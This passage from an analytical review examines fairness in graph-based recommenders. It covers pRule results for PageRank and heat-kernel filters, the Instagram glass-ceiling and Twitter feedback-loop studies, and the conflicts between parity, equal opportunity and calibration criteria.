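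The heat kernel at t = 3 had an average pRule of 46%, lower than PageRank at either setting. Its pRule was 5% on Twitter and 33% on Maven. The sweep ratio barely changed the overall figures (51% on average, with 23% of results at 80% or more), but it increased the disparity on both co-author networks. At a = 0.85, the pRule fell from 48% to 32% on ACM and from 75% to 58% on DBLP.

### Longer walks

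Raising a from 0.85 to 0.99 lengthens the average walk from 5.7 hops to 99. This change increased the pRule on ten of the twelve networks and raised its average from 50% to 67%, but it reduced average AUC from 79% to 75%.

The loss of AUC varied widely. On Citeseer the pRule tripled with no loss of AUC, and on Maven it rose by 27 points while AUC fell by two. AUC fell by 11 points on PubMed and by 23 on Twitter. On DBLP the pRule fell from 75% to 66%. On Amazon the pRule did not change, which suggests that few or no links connect the protected category to the part of the graph where the seeds are.

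### Limits of the twelve-network evidence

In eight of the twelve networks (Twitter, Citeseer, PubMed, Amazon, Ant, Log4J, Squirrel and Maven), the target community and the protected group share no members. All the seeds in these networks are unprotected, and a recommender that found only true community members would have a pRule of zero.

For DBLP, Krasanakis and colleagues report a pRule of 10% for actual community membership. This measure compares the fraction of protected nodes in the community with the fraction of other nodes in it. The community contains 1,039 of the 978,488 authors, or about 0.1%. A pRule of 10% is possible only if exactly two of the 193 protected authors, or 1%, belong to it. Protected authors are therefore about ten times as likely as others to be in the community, but this result depends on two people.

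The remaining networks, ACM and the two Facebook networks, have membership pRules of 51%, 91% and 91%. The filter's pRules at a = 0.85 are almost the same, at 48%, 91% and 94%. On the other nine networks, the filter's scores are more equal than membership. So the experiment provides little evidence that these filters widen the gap that already exists between groups in the community. It mostly measures how strongly they favour a community over a group outside it.

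Outside the social networks, the protected group is whichever community came next in the data. The experiment tried only one pair of groups per network, and another pair of venues or product categories might have given quite different figures. The twelve networks also provide fewer than twelve independent pieces of evidence, since three are call graphs of Java programs, two are Facebook friendship networks and two are co-author networks of computer scientists.

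A pRule also does not show which group has the lower scores. On Maven, almost all the unprotected nodes are libraries from projects unrelated to the target. If the protected project is near the target project, its libraries could score twice as high as the rest, and the pRule would be 50%, the same as if they scored half as high.

Recommenders in everyday use often start from one or two seeds, but the draws gave about 9 on the smaller Facebook network at the 10% setting and 84,000 on Amazon at the 30% setting.

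The heat-kernel results also contain an error. The paper's text gives the second setting as t = 5 and its tables give it as t = 7, but the detailed rows for the unmodified filter are identical to those for t = 3 on every network. Both sets of rows cannot be right, because the correction that multiplies each group's scores by a constant would then give identical results at the two settings, and in the same tables its results differ (on ACM, a pRule of 41% at one setting and 53% at the other). One set of rows is probably a copy of the other. Counting the duplicated rows only once raises the average pRule from 52% to 54% and the share of passing results from 21% to 22%, so the overall findings are much the same.

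### Four networks with every node as a seed

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues measured ordinary PageRank on four networks. They report each group's share of the nodes and of the PageRank, which together determine the pRule. The last two columns give the number of links to the other group divided by the number expected by chance, so 1 means no homophily and values near 0 mean that few links cross between groups.

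| Network | Nodes | Protected group | Share of nodes | Share of PageRank | pRule | Cross-links from protected | Cross-links from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOOKS | 92 | Left-leaning books | 47% | 46% | 96% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| BLOGS | 1,222 | Left-leaning blogs | 48% | 33% | 53% | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| DBLP | 13,015 | Women | 17% | 16% | 93% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| TWITTER | 18,470 | Left-leaning users | 61% | 57% | 85% | 0.07 | 0.03 |

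BLOGS, a network of hyperlinks between US political weblogs, is the only one below 80%. Its links are one-way, and left-leaning blogs linked to right-leaning ones much more often than the reverse.

The pRules are approximate because the shares have only two digits. For DBLP, rounding alone means the pRule could be anywhere from 86% to 100%. This DBLP network also differs from the one in the twelve-network experiment. It covers only authors at selected database and data-mining conferences, and the researchers used a software package to infer gender from names, which will have misclassified some people.

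Near-parity in DBLP's totals did not extend to the top of its ranking, where the highest-ranked woman was 22nd. If 17% of authors are women and rank were unrelated to gender, the chance of finding no woman in the first 21 places would be about 2%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures the minority's share of the top 10% of nodes by PageRank. It varies homophily while keeping network size fixed and the minority at 30%, so its networks appear to be simulated. How the minority's share changed after a round of link recommendations depended on both the recommendation algorithm and the network's initial homophily.

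Later measurements only partly agree with three of these four rows. For the Twitter network, Wang and colleagues report PageRank shares of 42% and 58%, which imply a pRule of about 87%, close to the earlier figure. For the blogs, they report 48% and 52%, which imply a pRule of 85% or 100%, depending on which side the first number belongs to. Both values are far above the earlier 53%. The two papers use almost the same number of nodes and links, so different data probably isn't the cause. They may have handled link direction differently, which could explain the gap because the low figure depends on one side linking across more than the other. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the 53% figure is too doubtful to quote on its own.

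Wang and colleagues' version of the book network has 105 books instead of 92 because it keeps 13 that are politically neutral. These neutral books make up 12% of the network but receive about 10% of the PageRank, which gives them a pRule of roughly 78% against the rest. The left-leaning and right-leaning books are both close to parity, so the 92-book version leaves out the only group that falls short.

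### One Twitter network under five settings

Both studies used the same Twitter data, so comparing them shows how much the setting matters on the same network. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues protected the larger side and Krasanakis and colleagues the smaller, but this choice does not affect the pRule when every node is a seed.

| Seeds | Filter | AUC | pRule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node | PageRank, a = 0.85 | not applicable | 85% |
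| One side | PageRank, a = 0.85 | 97% | 13% |
| One side | PageRank, a = 0.99 | 74% | 69% |
| One side | PageRank, a = 0.99, with sweep ratio | 98% | 60% |
| One side | Heat kernel, t = 3 | 90% | 5% |

The sweep ratio row has an AUC of 98%, although its pRule is a moderate-looking 60%. On this network the target community is everyone outside the protected group, so a random unprotected user has a 98% chance of outranking a random protected one. This is probably because the sweep ratio removes most of the variation due to degree, so scores differ little within each group. A fairly small gap between the group averages is then enough to separate the groups almost perfectly, and a short list of recommendations would contain few protected users, if any.

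### Seeds from one community and seeds from everywhere

In 2023, Krasanakis and Papadopoulos tested both kinds of seeding with eight filters: PageRank at a = 0.85 and 0.9, and heat kernels at t = 1 and 3, each with column and symmetric normalisation.

The experiments on recommending community members used three networks. The first, Citeseer, had two target topics and a third topic that was protected. The second was a set of Facebook friendships among 156 high-school students, where the communities were school classes and the protected group was female students. The third came from the social network Pokec, where the communities were users interested in cooking or in sports and the protected attribute was gender. The seeds were 10%, 30% or 50% of each community's known members. The Facebook and Pokec networks fill a gap left by the 2021 experiment, because a school class or a cooking group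 can include members of both sexes.

The other task, diffusion, had no target community. The researchers gave random priors between 0 and 1 to 30%, 50% or 70% of all nodes and used the filter to spread them. They ran the task on the same three networks and on versions of the political books and blogs networks.

| Filter | pRule, community seeds | pRule, random priors |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank, a = 0.85, column | 60% | 92% |
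| PageRank, a = 0.9, column | 63% | 92% |
| Heat kernel, t = 1, column | 48% | 91% |
| Heat kernel, t = 3, column | 58% | 90% |
| PageRank, a = 0.85, symmetric | 59% | 93% |
| PageRank, a = 0.9, symmetric | 62% | 93% |
| Heat kernel, t = 1, symmetric | 45% | 93% |
| Heat kernel, t = 3, symmetric | 56% | 93% |

Every filter's average is below 80% with community seeds, where the shortest walks do worst, and near or above 90% with random priors. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos conclude that biased priors contribute more to disparity than biased links do. The comparison supports this for the networks they used, but it somewhat understates the effect of the links. When half the nodes start with a value of their own, the filter doesn't need to spread values far, and a heat kernel at t = 1 leaves 37% of each value at its starting node. The filters also stopped after 20 hops, which cuts off about a tenth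 of PageRank's weight at a = 0.9.

These figures are averages over networks, so they do not isolate the gap between men and women. Citeseer may account for much of the shortfall. In the 2021 experiment, its pRule was 13% with the same filter (PageRank at a = 0.85, symmetric). If it were equally low here, the school and Pokec networks would have to average about 82% to produce the 59% in the table. This is a rough guess because the 2023 study protected a different topic and drew its seeds differently. The Pokec data are also limited. The sample keeps only the first 100,000 of more than 30 million links, so the average user in it has four friends.

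## Harms to users and to items

A gap in scores harms someone only when the scores affect what people see or do. Users who receive recommendations can miss a group, a contact or a piece of information, or get less accurate suggestions than other users. Items are whatever the system suggests, such as people, papers or software libraries. They can lose visibility when the system rarely suggests them, and the people behind them can lose income, citations or support.

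A low score can harm users, items or both, depending on how the system uses it. In the six-node network, nodes 4, 5 and 6 score low when node 1 is the seed. If node 1 is the only known member of an engineers' group and the system invites high scorers to join, nodes 4, 5 and 6 are harmed as users because they are not invited. If the system instead shows node 1 a list of possible contacts, those three nodes lose visibility as items, and node 1 loses the chance to meet them.

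### One person on both sides

On a social network, each member receives suggestions and also appears in other members' suggestions. With symmetric normalisation and two-way links, the score of node v from seed s equals the score of node s from seed v, whatever the hop weights. In the six-node network with a = 0.85, nodes 1 and 3 each score 0.204 from the other. With column normalisation, node 3 scores 0.250 from node 1, but node 1 scores 0.167 from node 3, because node 3 has three links and node 1 has two.

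Even when two members score equally as suggestions for each other, the system may suggest only one of them to the other. A member with hundreds of contacts has many strong candidates for a few places, while a member with two contacts has few strong candidates. The member with two contacts may therefore see the popular member in their suggestions but never appear in the popular member's. The less connected member has a full list as a user but almost no visibility as an item, so checking only one side can miss the problem.

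### Instagram and the glass ceiling

On a social network, a user with a low score appears in fewer suggestions, and so gains fewer new links and then fewer opportunities. There is good evidence that suggestions create links. *WTF* (Gupta, Goel and colleagues) credits Twitter's "Who to Follow" service with creating millions of connections a day, and *Recommendation systems on social networks* (Su, 2018) describes a randomised experiment in which that service drastically changed individual users' networks. There is also evidence that links create opportunities. Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly varied the contacts it suggested to more than 20 million members, and the new ties affected who moved to which jobs.

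These results do not show that women or members of a minority lose jobs because a graph filter gives them low scores. A field test in *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2018) comes closer to documenting a loss for users. Fewer women than men saw an ad for science and technology careers that was meant to be gender-neutral. However, the test involved no graph filter, and the gap arose because ads cost more to show to younger women.

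The best-known study of suggestions themselves is *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks* by Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau (2018). They collected data on 550,000 Instagram users in 2014, before the site began suggesting accounts, and simulated two recommenders on it. The first was Adamic-Adar, which counts shared contacts and gives less weight to popular ones. The second was a random walk of two hops. Martineau (2018), in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, reports the results:

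| Users counted | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Whole sample | 54% |
| At least 10 likes or comments | 48% |
| At least 10 suggestions, Adamic-Adar | 36% |
| At least 23 suggestions, Adamic-Adar | 26% |
| At least 10 suggestions, random walk | 30% |
| At least 12 suggestions, random walk | 28% |

Martineau describes most of these figures as percentages of all women, but her 48% for women and 52% for men add up to 100%, so they are almost certainly shares of the users above each threshold.

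The cause was unequal homophily. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on other men's photos as on women's, while women favoured other women by a factor of only 1.1. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) explains that this difference was enough to outweigh women's majority. In the accompanying mathematical model, recommendations push the disadvantaged group's share of links further below its share of the population. The recommenders amplify a bias that already exists in the network.

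The table makes the size of the amplification look more certain than it is. Martineau links the thresholds of 23 and 12 suggestions to the top 0.1% of users. If that is right, the group with at least 10 random-walk suggestions is almost as small, while the group with at least 10 likes is much larger. Women's share falls towards the top even without a recommender, so part of the drop from 48% to 30% comes from comparing a broad group with a very select one. A comparison within the top 0.1% would be fairer, but the two accounts differ on women's share of that group without a recommender. Martineau puts women at 54% of the most engaged 0.1%, while The Morning Paper describes them as under-represented at the top.

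Totals can hide a gender gap among the most popular accounts. In another Instagram dataset, used in *A Unified Seeding Framework* (2020), women were 58.7% of the users who received likes or comments, and they received 59.0% of the likes and 59.3% of the comments. By that measure there is no disparity, so any glass ceiling would have to be among the most popular accounts.

### When accepted suggestions become links

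Recommendations create a feedback loop because people who accept them add new links, which affect the next round of scores.

Twitter provides the clearest field evidence that this loop favours popular accounts. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, compared the four weeks before Twitter launched "Who to Follow" in mid-2010 with the four weeks after. New links rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained followers about 50% faster than before. Those with fewer than 10,000 gained them about 15% faster, but their share of all new followers fell by roughly 5%.

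Su and colleagues trace the pattern to three causes:

- **Suggestions follow popularity.** They prove that in a random network with fixed numbers of links, a two-hop recommender suggests each account roughly in proportion to its followers.
- **Natural growth is slower than proportional.** An account with 100 times as many followers as another gets about 100 times as many suggestions, but without a recommender it would gain fewer than 100 times as many new followers. Natural growth would therefore narrow the relative gap, while suggestions tend to preserve it.
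- **People accept popular suggestions more often.** This widens the gap further. Su and colleagues think name recognition may be the reason.

The study did not compare demographic groups. Its results imply a loss for a minority only where few of its members are among the popular accounts, as in the networks with a glass ceiling.

Two simulation studies follow groups over many rounds. *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (Fabbri, Croci and colleagues, 2021) used data from Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and varied homophily and the minority's size by changing group labels and links. *Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) used synthetic networks. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* reprints this second study, so it does not count as separate evidence.

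| | Fabbri and colleagues | Ferrara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 500,000 users | 1,000 nodes |
| Rounds | 20 | 30 |
| Who gets suggestions | A random 20% of users per round | Every node in every round |
| Change to links | Accepted links added, none removed | One link added per node, one removed at random |
| Outcome measured | Minority's share of all suggestions | Minority's share of the top 10% by PageRank |

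In Fabbri and colleagues' simulations, a homophilous minority made up more than its share of every recommender's suggestions, and a heterophilous one made up less. The advantage grew fastest under a method that learns from patterns of who follows whom and under SALSA, the random-walk method used in Twitter's service. The results changed little with how users chose among the suggestions.

The minority's gain in exposure went to very few of its members. In a network with a homophilous 10% minority, the best-connected 1% of that minority held more than 75% of the minority's exposure after five rounds. Group totals would show the minority gaining exposure while nearly all its members were becoming harder to find.

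Ferrara and colleagues tested five recommenders, including personalised PageRank at a = 0.85. Personalised PageRank usually left the minority's visibility about the same, but when visibility changed, it fell more often than it rose. These losses occurred mostly in networks where both groups were heterophilous. Minorities in such networks tend to start out over-represented at the top, so part of the loss may be a move towards parity. Only Node2Vec, which places nodes in a geometric space and suggests near neighbours, made follower counts more equal over time.

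The two studies seem to disagree about networks in which both groups are homophilous. Fabbri and colleagues found that the minority gained, while Ferrara and colleagues found that it lost when both groups had homophily of 0.8. This is probably because they measure homophily differently. In Fabbri and colleagues' network, each group had about 90% of its links within the group. A 30% minority needs a much stronger preference for its own members to reach 90% than the majority does. On Ferrara and colleagues' scale, those preferences are roughly 0.95 for the minority and 0.82 for the majority, if members of both groups make equally many links. Ferrara and colleagues also found that the minority gained when its homophily was higher than the majority's (0.9 against 0.7).

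Both simulations give recommenders more influence than they had on Twitter, where the recommender's launch raised the number of new links by less than a quarter. Fabbri and colleagues' settings add about 2 million links to a network that started with 2.8 million, and every new link comes from a suggestion. In Ferrara and colleagues' networks, a node with 30 outgoing links would keep only about 11 of them. Ferrara and colleagues also assume that all five recommenders give equally relevant suggestions, and did not check their results against real networks.

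Harm can also take time to appear. In the simulations in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions could make the number of links per person more equal at first but much less equal in the long run. The effects persisted after the suggestions stopped, partly because the altered network still influenced which links people made on their own. An audit soon after launch could therefore find an improvement even when the long-term effect is harmful, and turning the recommender off would not immediately undo the harm.

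The feedback loop also affects users. *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) simulated users who repeatedly received recommendations and added them to their histories. The loop's effect was generally stronger for users in the minority group.

### Scientific papers, venues and authors

In science, a paper with a low score may never reach a reader who would have cited it. Its authors then lose citations, and perhaps jobs or grants. The reader also gets an incomplete picture of the evidence if a search skips a small research area. This was Krasanakis and colleagues' concern in the diabetes network, but they measured only the scores and assumed the later effects.

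They also suggest protecting older publication venues from newer ones, for example when the older venues have handled fewer papers. New venues can also be at a disadvantage, depending on the direction of the links. If score flows only from a paper to those it cites, a paper that nobody has cited receives no score unless it is a seed. If links run both ways, a new paper can also receive score from the papers it cites. *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2021) warns that researchers often ignore link direction for simplicity, although it is crucial to how ranking algorithms behave. Krasanakis and colleagues treated all links as two-way, so their experiment could not detect this harm to new papers.

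The co-author networks also do not show what happens to under-cited authors. A link in these networks represents a joint paper, so an author with few citations but many co-authors near the seed authors can score well, while a widely cited author who works alone cannot. Measuring this harm would require a citation network and a record of what readers cited after seeing the suggestions.

### Software that nobody examines

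When a method or library gets a low score, any harm falls on the people who write, maintain or rely on it, since the software has no interests of its own. If a developer's search misses a pivotal subsystem, the planned change may break something there. Krasanakis and colleagues did not follow developers or count faults, so their work does not show that low scores lead to broken programs, though this is plausible.

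Closeness in a call graph is also an imperfect guide to risk. Two subsystems can affect each other through a shared file or database without either calling the other, and equalising their scores would not reveal that connection.

The choice of link direction can hide an important library. Suppose library B depends only on library A, and 1,000 other libraries depend on B. If score flows from each library to the ones it depends on, all the score B passes on goes to A. If links are two-way and the filter uses column normalisation, B splits that score among 1,001 neighbours, and A gets about 0.1% of it. A funder or security team that used the two-way scores to decide which libraries to support or inspect could overlook A, even though a fault in A could affect all the others.

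When preparing all four software networks, Krasanakis and colleagues deleted libraries and methods with only one link, which would have removed A. Their results therefore exclude the least connected code, which a filter is most likely to miss.

### Audits that cover both sides

On a shopping site, low-scoring items lose views and possibly sales, and users with unusual tastes may get poor suggestions. One error can cause both harms. In the earlier example of eight film viewers, personalised PageRank at a = 0.85 suggests the blockbuster, rather than the other niche film, to someone who has watched only one niche film. The other niche film loses a likely viewer, and the user gets a worse suggestion. Showing that film to a fan of mainstream films would also increase its exposure, but would give that user a worse suggestion. Whether extra exposure for niche items helps or harms users therefore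 depends partly on which users see them.

In *Examining Fairness in Graph-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Di Palma, Anelli and colleagues (2023) audited eight graph-based recommenders and compared leading ones with classical methods on Amazon purchase data. The graph methods were more accurate, but the classical methods gave more exposure to less popular items. Neither type was clearly fairer across groups of users.

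They also divided the graph methods into those that pass values explicitly from hop to hop and those that use a mathematical shortcut. The shortcut methods include the closed-form filter GF-CF. The table gives the best result of each type for lists of 20 products from Amazon's menswear data:

| Measure | Hop by hop | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.088 | 0.091 |
| Less popular items in the average list | 38% | 18% |
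| Gap between user groups, from rankings (lower is better) | 0.0002 | 0.0123 |
| Gap between user groups, from ratings (lower is better) | 0.0169 | 0.0022 |

The best results in different rows come from different models, so no single model achieves all the results in a column. GF-CF has the highest accuracy, but less popular items make up at most 18% of its lists, since that is the highest share for any shortcut method. Each type of model does better on one of the two measures of user fairness, so a general claim about user fairness is hard to defend.

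The clearest conflict in this audit is between accuracy and item exposure. User fairness and item exposure are easier to combine, because hop-by-hop methods that weight all neighbours equally generally did acceptably on both. Di Palma and colleagues conclude that graph methods sacrifice both for accuracy, but the evidence is stronger for item exposure, since their comparison found no winner on user fairness.

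In a second audit, *Comprehensive Assessment of Robustness in Fairness of GNN-based Recommender Systems against Attacks*, Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues tested how easily small changes to the links in the graph can worsen fairness. They used three graph neural networks on films, music and insurance products, and added or deleted links to widen the gap between users of different genders or ages, or between popular and less popular items. A limited number of changes could make results noticeably less fair between user groups. Fairness between item groups changed less, largely because the results were already very unequal, so this stability is not a sign of fairness.

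These were deliberate attacks by someone with full knowledge of the model. Ordinary changes in users' behaviour would be less targeted, but a feedback loop keeps changing the links, so a platform that passes a user-fairness audit might not pass a year later.

### Bias or lack of interest

A low score may mean only that few people want the item. A reader of The Morning Paper's article objected to the Instagram study on these grounds, arguing that people follow accounts with good pictures, so a small difference in quality between men's and women's photos could make the recommendations fair. The study controlled for how much each user posted, which is not the same as quality. The Morning Paper replied that if quality is the same with and without a recommender, any extra gap must come from the recommender. This is a good answer for the extra gap but does not explain the gap that existed before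 the recommender was introduced.

Acceptance rates provide some evidence of whether a recommender's scores understate interest in one group. Suppose a platform takes 10,000 women and 10,000 men with equal scores and shows them at random in the same position on users' lists. If users follow 300 from each group, the scores predict interest equally well for both. If they follow 450 of the women and 300 of the men, the scores understate interest in women. The random placement is needed because people tend to choose whatever is at the top of a list.

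Even with this test, an effect of past exposure can look like a preference. If users accept familiar names more often, and past recommendations made those names familiar, then a low acceptance rate for other names is partly a result of the feedback loop. Hiding names and follower counts from some users would help separate preference from past exposure. Withholding suggestions from a group of users would also show which links people make unprompted, although the recommender may already have changed the network around them.

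Other networks need different evidence. For papers, experts could judge relevance without seeing the author or venue. For software, the history of a program shows which parts developers had to change together. If they repeatedly had to change a low-scoring subsystem along with the seed code, the low score was a mistake.

### Uncertain communities

An analyst can measure harm to a community only after deciding who belongs to it. If the data do not record membership, an algorithm has to find communities from the links, and Krasanakis and colleagues note that community boundaries can be vague in large graphs.

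In the six-node network, a single link can decide the community of an uncertain member. Suppose the link between nodes 3 and 4 is replaced by a new node, M, that is linked to both. The sweep procedure looks for the cut with the lowest conductance, but two cuts now tie at 1/7, one placing M in the first triangle's community and the other placing it in the second's. Adding a link from M to node 2 would put M in the first community, while adding one to node 5 instead would put it in the second.

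Suppose the second community is the protected group and node 1 is the seed, with column normalisation and a = 0.85. Including M in the protected group barely changes the measured disparity, as the pRule is 21% without M and 22% with it. But M's group matters a lot to M if the system multiplies each group's scores by a constant to reach parity. M's score falls from 0.092 to 0.061 if M is outside the protected group, which ranks it last of the seven nodes, and rises to 0.233 if M is inside, which ranks it first.

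A finding of harm to a detected community can be sound even when nobody can say whether a particular member was harmed. Rerunning the detection algorithm with a few links added or removed would identify the nodes that change communities. Claims about harm to those individuals need evidence beyond their detected labels.

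## Criteria that consider relevance, rank and individuals

The pRule and φ-fairness compare the scores of two groups without considering who belongs to the target community. A filter can therefore fail these criteria because its recommendations are correct, or pass them by recommending the wrong people. Other criteria consider community membership, each node's rank, or outcomes for individual nodes.

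### The case against score parity

Krasanakis and colleagues want protected nodes to appear in recommendations often but not erroneously. These aims are incompatible on the Twitter network of political retweets. The target community there is the 11,355 users outside the protected group of 7,115, so recommending any protected user is an error.

| Scores (PageRank, a = 0.85) | AUC | pRule |
|---|---|---|
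| Unmodified | 97% | 13% |
| Priors edited to reach a pRule of 80% | 68% | 82–83% |
| Priors edited to reach full parity | 58% | 99% |
| Score moved directly from one group to the other | 31% | 84% |

Raising the pRule from 13% to 99% cut the AUC from 97% to 58%. The method in the last row did worse than guessing, because it ranked a random non-member above a random member 69% of the time.

If the system draws its recommendations in proportion to the scores, about 92% of them go to members at a pRule of 13%, and 67% at a pRule of 80%. At full parity, 61% go to members, which is their share of the network and therefore the same share that random selection would give them.

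In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) make two general objections to requiring equal selection rates. First, the requirement rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the outcome is more common in one group. Second, it doesn't ensure fairness, because a system can pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other as long as the percentages match. They note that this can happen without ill intent when there is little data about one of the groups.

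The main objection to criteria based on relevance is that labels and past links may be biased. A membership list records who joined, and people rarely join groups they have never heard of. Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, give the example of professional networks, where closed circles of men pass on more job leads. They cite models in which white women receive 33% fewer leads on average. A filter that reproduces such links accurately also reproduces the exclusion. The seeds can also be misleading, as in Krasanakis and Papadopoulos's example of circles and triangles.

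This reply may be sound in general, but it hardly applies to the Twitter case. The label there is political side, and nobody has suggested that thousands of users on one side belong to the other. Parity is the wrong criterion if the task is to find one side's supporters. It may be reasonable for suggesting accounts worth following, but then "same side" was the wrong label to test against.

### Equal opportunity

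Hardt and colleagues propose comparing only the people who deserve the good outcome. For a recommender, equal opportunity means that relevant nodes have the same chance of a recommendation in both groups:

P(recommended | relevant and protected) = P(recommended | relevant and not protected)

In other words, the true positive rates are equal. A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires equal false positive rates.

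Take 100 protected nodes, 10 of them relevant, and 100 other nodes, 40 of them relevant. The recommender has 50 places to fill.

| Selection | Protected nodes chosen | Others chosen | pRule | True positive rate, protected | True positive rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect recommender | 10, all relevant | 40, all relevant | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Smallest change that passes the 80% test | 23, of which 10 relevant | 27, all relevant | 85% | 100% | 67.5% |
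| Same counts, wrong protected nodes | 23, none relevant | 27, all relevant | 85% | 0% | 67.5% |

The perfect recommender satisfies equal opportunity but fails the 80% test badly. The smallest correction that passes is to choose 23 and 27, since 22 and 28 gives only 79%. This correction replaces 13 relevant nodes with irrelevant ones. The recommender in the last row has the same pRule even though it misses every relevant protected node, which is the abuse that Hardt and colleagues warn about.

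"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" argues that equal opportunity gives a system's owner better incentives. If a filter finds a smaller share of the relevant nodes in the protected group than among other nodes, the owner can close the gap by lowering performance for everyone else or by finding better evidence about the protected group. In a graph, this evidence could be more seed nodes from that group.

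Whether the groups have equal true positive rates depends on the threshold used to cut off the list. In the six-node example, with nodes 2 and 4 as the hidden members, a threshold of 0.1 finds both, so each group's rate is 100%. At 0.15 the filter still finds node 2 but misses node 4, and the rate for node 4's group falls to 0%. Each group has only one relevant node, so its rate can only be 0% or 100%.

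If no protected nodes are relevant, the protected group's true positive rate is zero divided by zero, so equal opportunity is undefined. This rules it out on eight networks in the twelve-network experiment, where the target community and the protected group do not overlap. An analyst could still compare false positive rates on seven of these, but not on Twitter, where every unprotected node belongs to the target community. Equal opportunity is defined on DBLP, but only two protected authors are relevant, so a single author changes the protected group's true positive rate by 50 percentage points.

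### When the labels are biased

The main weakness of equal opportunity is that it assumes the labels are correct. Suppose that in the 200-node example another 30 protected nodes would have made good members but never received an invitation. Only 10 of the 40 suitable protected nodes are then labelled relevant. The "perfect" recommender reaches 25% of the suitable protected nodes and 100% of the suitable unprotected nodes, but both rates are still 100% when measured against the labels. The pRule of 25%, which looked like a false alarm, correctly reflects the disparity.

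However, forcing parity would do little to fix this. Parity can show here that members are missing, but it does not help find them. If the filter fills the 13 extra protected places at random from the 90 unlabelled nodes, only about four of those places will go to suitable nodes.

*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) collects older criticisms of this kind, including an essay's argument that equality of opportunity cannot deal with "stunted ambition", meaning people who never developed an aim because of how they grew up. On a social network, these would be users who never joined an engineers' group because nobody like them was in it. Equality of opportunity does not cover them because they count as irrelevant.

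Hardt and colleagues prove that situations calling for different intuitive judgements of fairness can produce identical joint statistics of group, label and prediction. No test that uses only those three variables can distinguish such situations, so more data of the same kind won't settle whether the labels are biased. An analyst needs outside evidence, such as what happens when the platform invites a random sample of non-members.

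### Which criteria conflict when base rates differ

The base rate is the fraction of a group that is relevant. In the example, the base rates are 10% and 40%. Two results from research on criminal risk scores show that some criteria are incompatible when base rates differ between groups.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examines COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and the paper shows that when base rates differ in this way, a rating that is equally reliable for both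 groups has unequal error rates.

The argument needs only counting. If p is a group's base rate and TPR its true positive rate, then correct selections make up p × TPR of the group. Each one comes with (1 − precision)/precision wrong selections on average. Dividing the wrong selections by the irrelevant fraction of the group, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

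If two groups have equal precision and TPR but different base rates p, their false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times that for white defendants.

The 200-node example allows two lists of 50 that find the same number of relevant nodes:

| | List A: 14 protected, 36 others | List B: 10 protected, 40 others |
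|---|---|---|
| Relevant nodes found | 8 and 32 | 8 and 32 |
| True positive rates | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% |
| False positive rates | 6.7% and 6.7% | 2.2% and 13.3% |
| Precision | 57% and 89% | 80% and 80% |
| pRule | 39% | 25% |

List A satisfies equalised odds, but its recommended protected nodes are much less likely to be relevant than its recommended unprotected nodes. List B has equal precision for both groups, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, but it violates equalised odds because the groups' false positive rates differ.

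Neither list passes the 80% test. If both error rates are equal across the groups, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). For list A that is 30 points × 0.73, or about 22 points. The gap closes only when TPR equals FPR, which would make the recommender no better than guessing.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores, without any threshold. They consider three conditions:

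- Calibration: among nodes with a score of 0.3, 30% are relevant, whichever group they belong to.
- Balance for the positive class: relevant nodes have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: irrelevant nodes have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration makes a group's total score equal its number of relevant nodes. Let x be the average score of irrelevant nodes and y that of relevant ones, the same in both groups because of the balance conditions. The example then gives two equations:

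90x + 10y = 10

60x + 40y = 40

When base rates differ, the two equations have only one solution, x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the equations would be identical and have many solutions. With different base rates and imperfect scores, at least one of the three conditions must fail.

These theorems do not prove that fairness is impossible, although people often cite them as if they did. List B satisfies both equal opportunity and equal precision, so those two criteria are compatible. Chouldechova's formula also allows precision, false positive rates and true positive rates all to be equal across groups when a list contains only relevant nodes. For example, a recommender with only 20 places could choose 4 of the 10 relevant protected nodes and 16 of the 40 relevant others. Both groups would then have a precision of 100%, a false positive rate of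 zero and a true positive rate of 40%, although most relevant nodes would be missing from the list.

The conflict between these criteria shrinks as the groups' base rates get closer. With base rates of 10% and 11%, equal precision and equal true positive rates would make one group's false positive rate only about 11% higher than the other's. The base rates also depend on which nodes are labelled relevant. If the 30 uninvited nodes count as relevant, both groups have a base rate of 40% and the conflict disappears.

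A graph filter's raw scores aren't calibrated for either group. A PageRank score, for example, is the share of time a random walker spends at a node, so a score of 0.25 does not mean a 25% chance of membership. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues becomes relevant only after someone converts the scores into probabilities.

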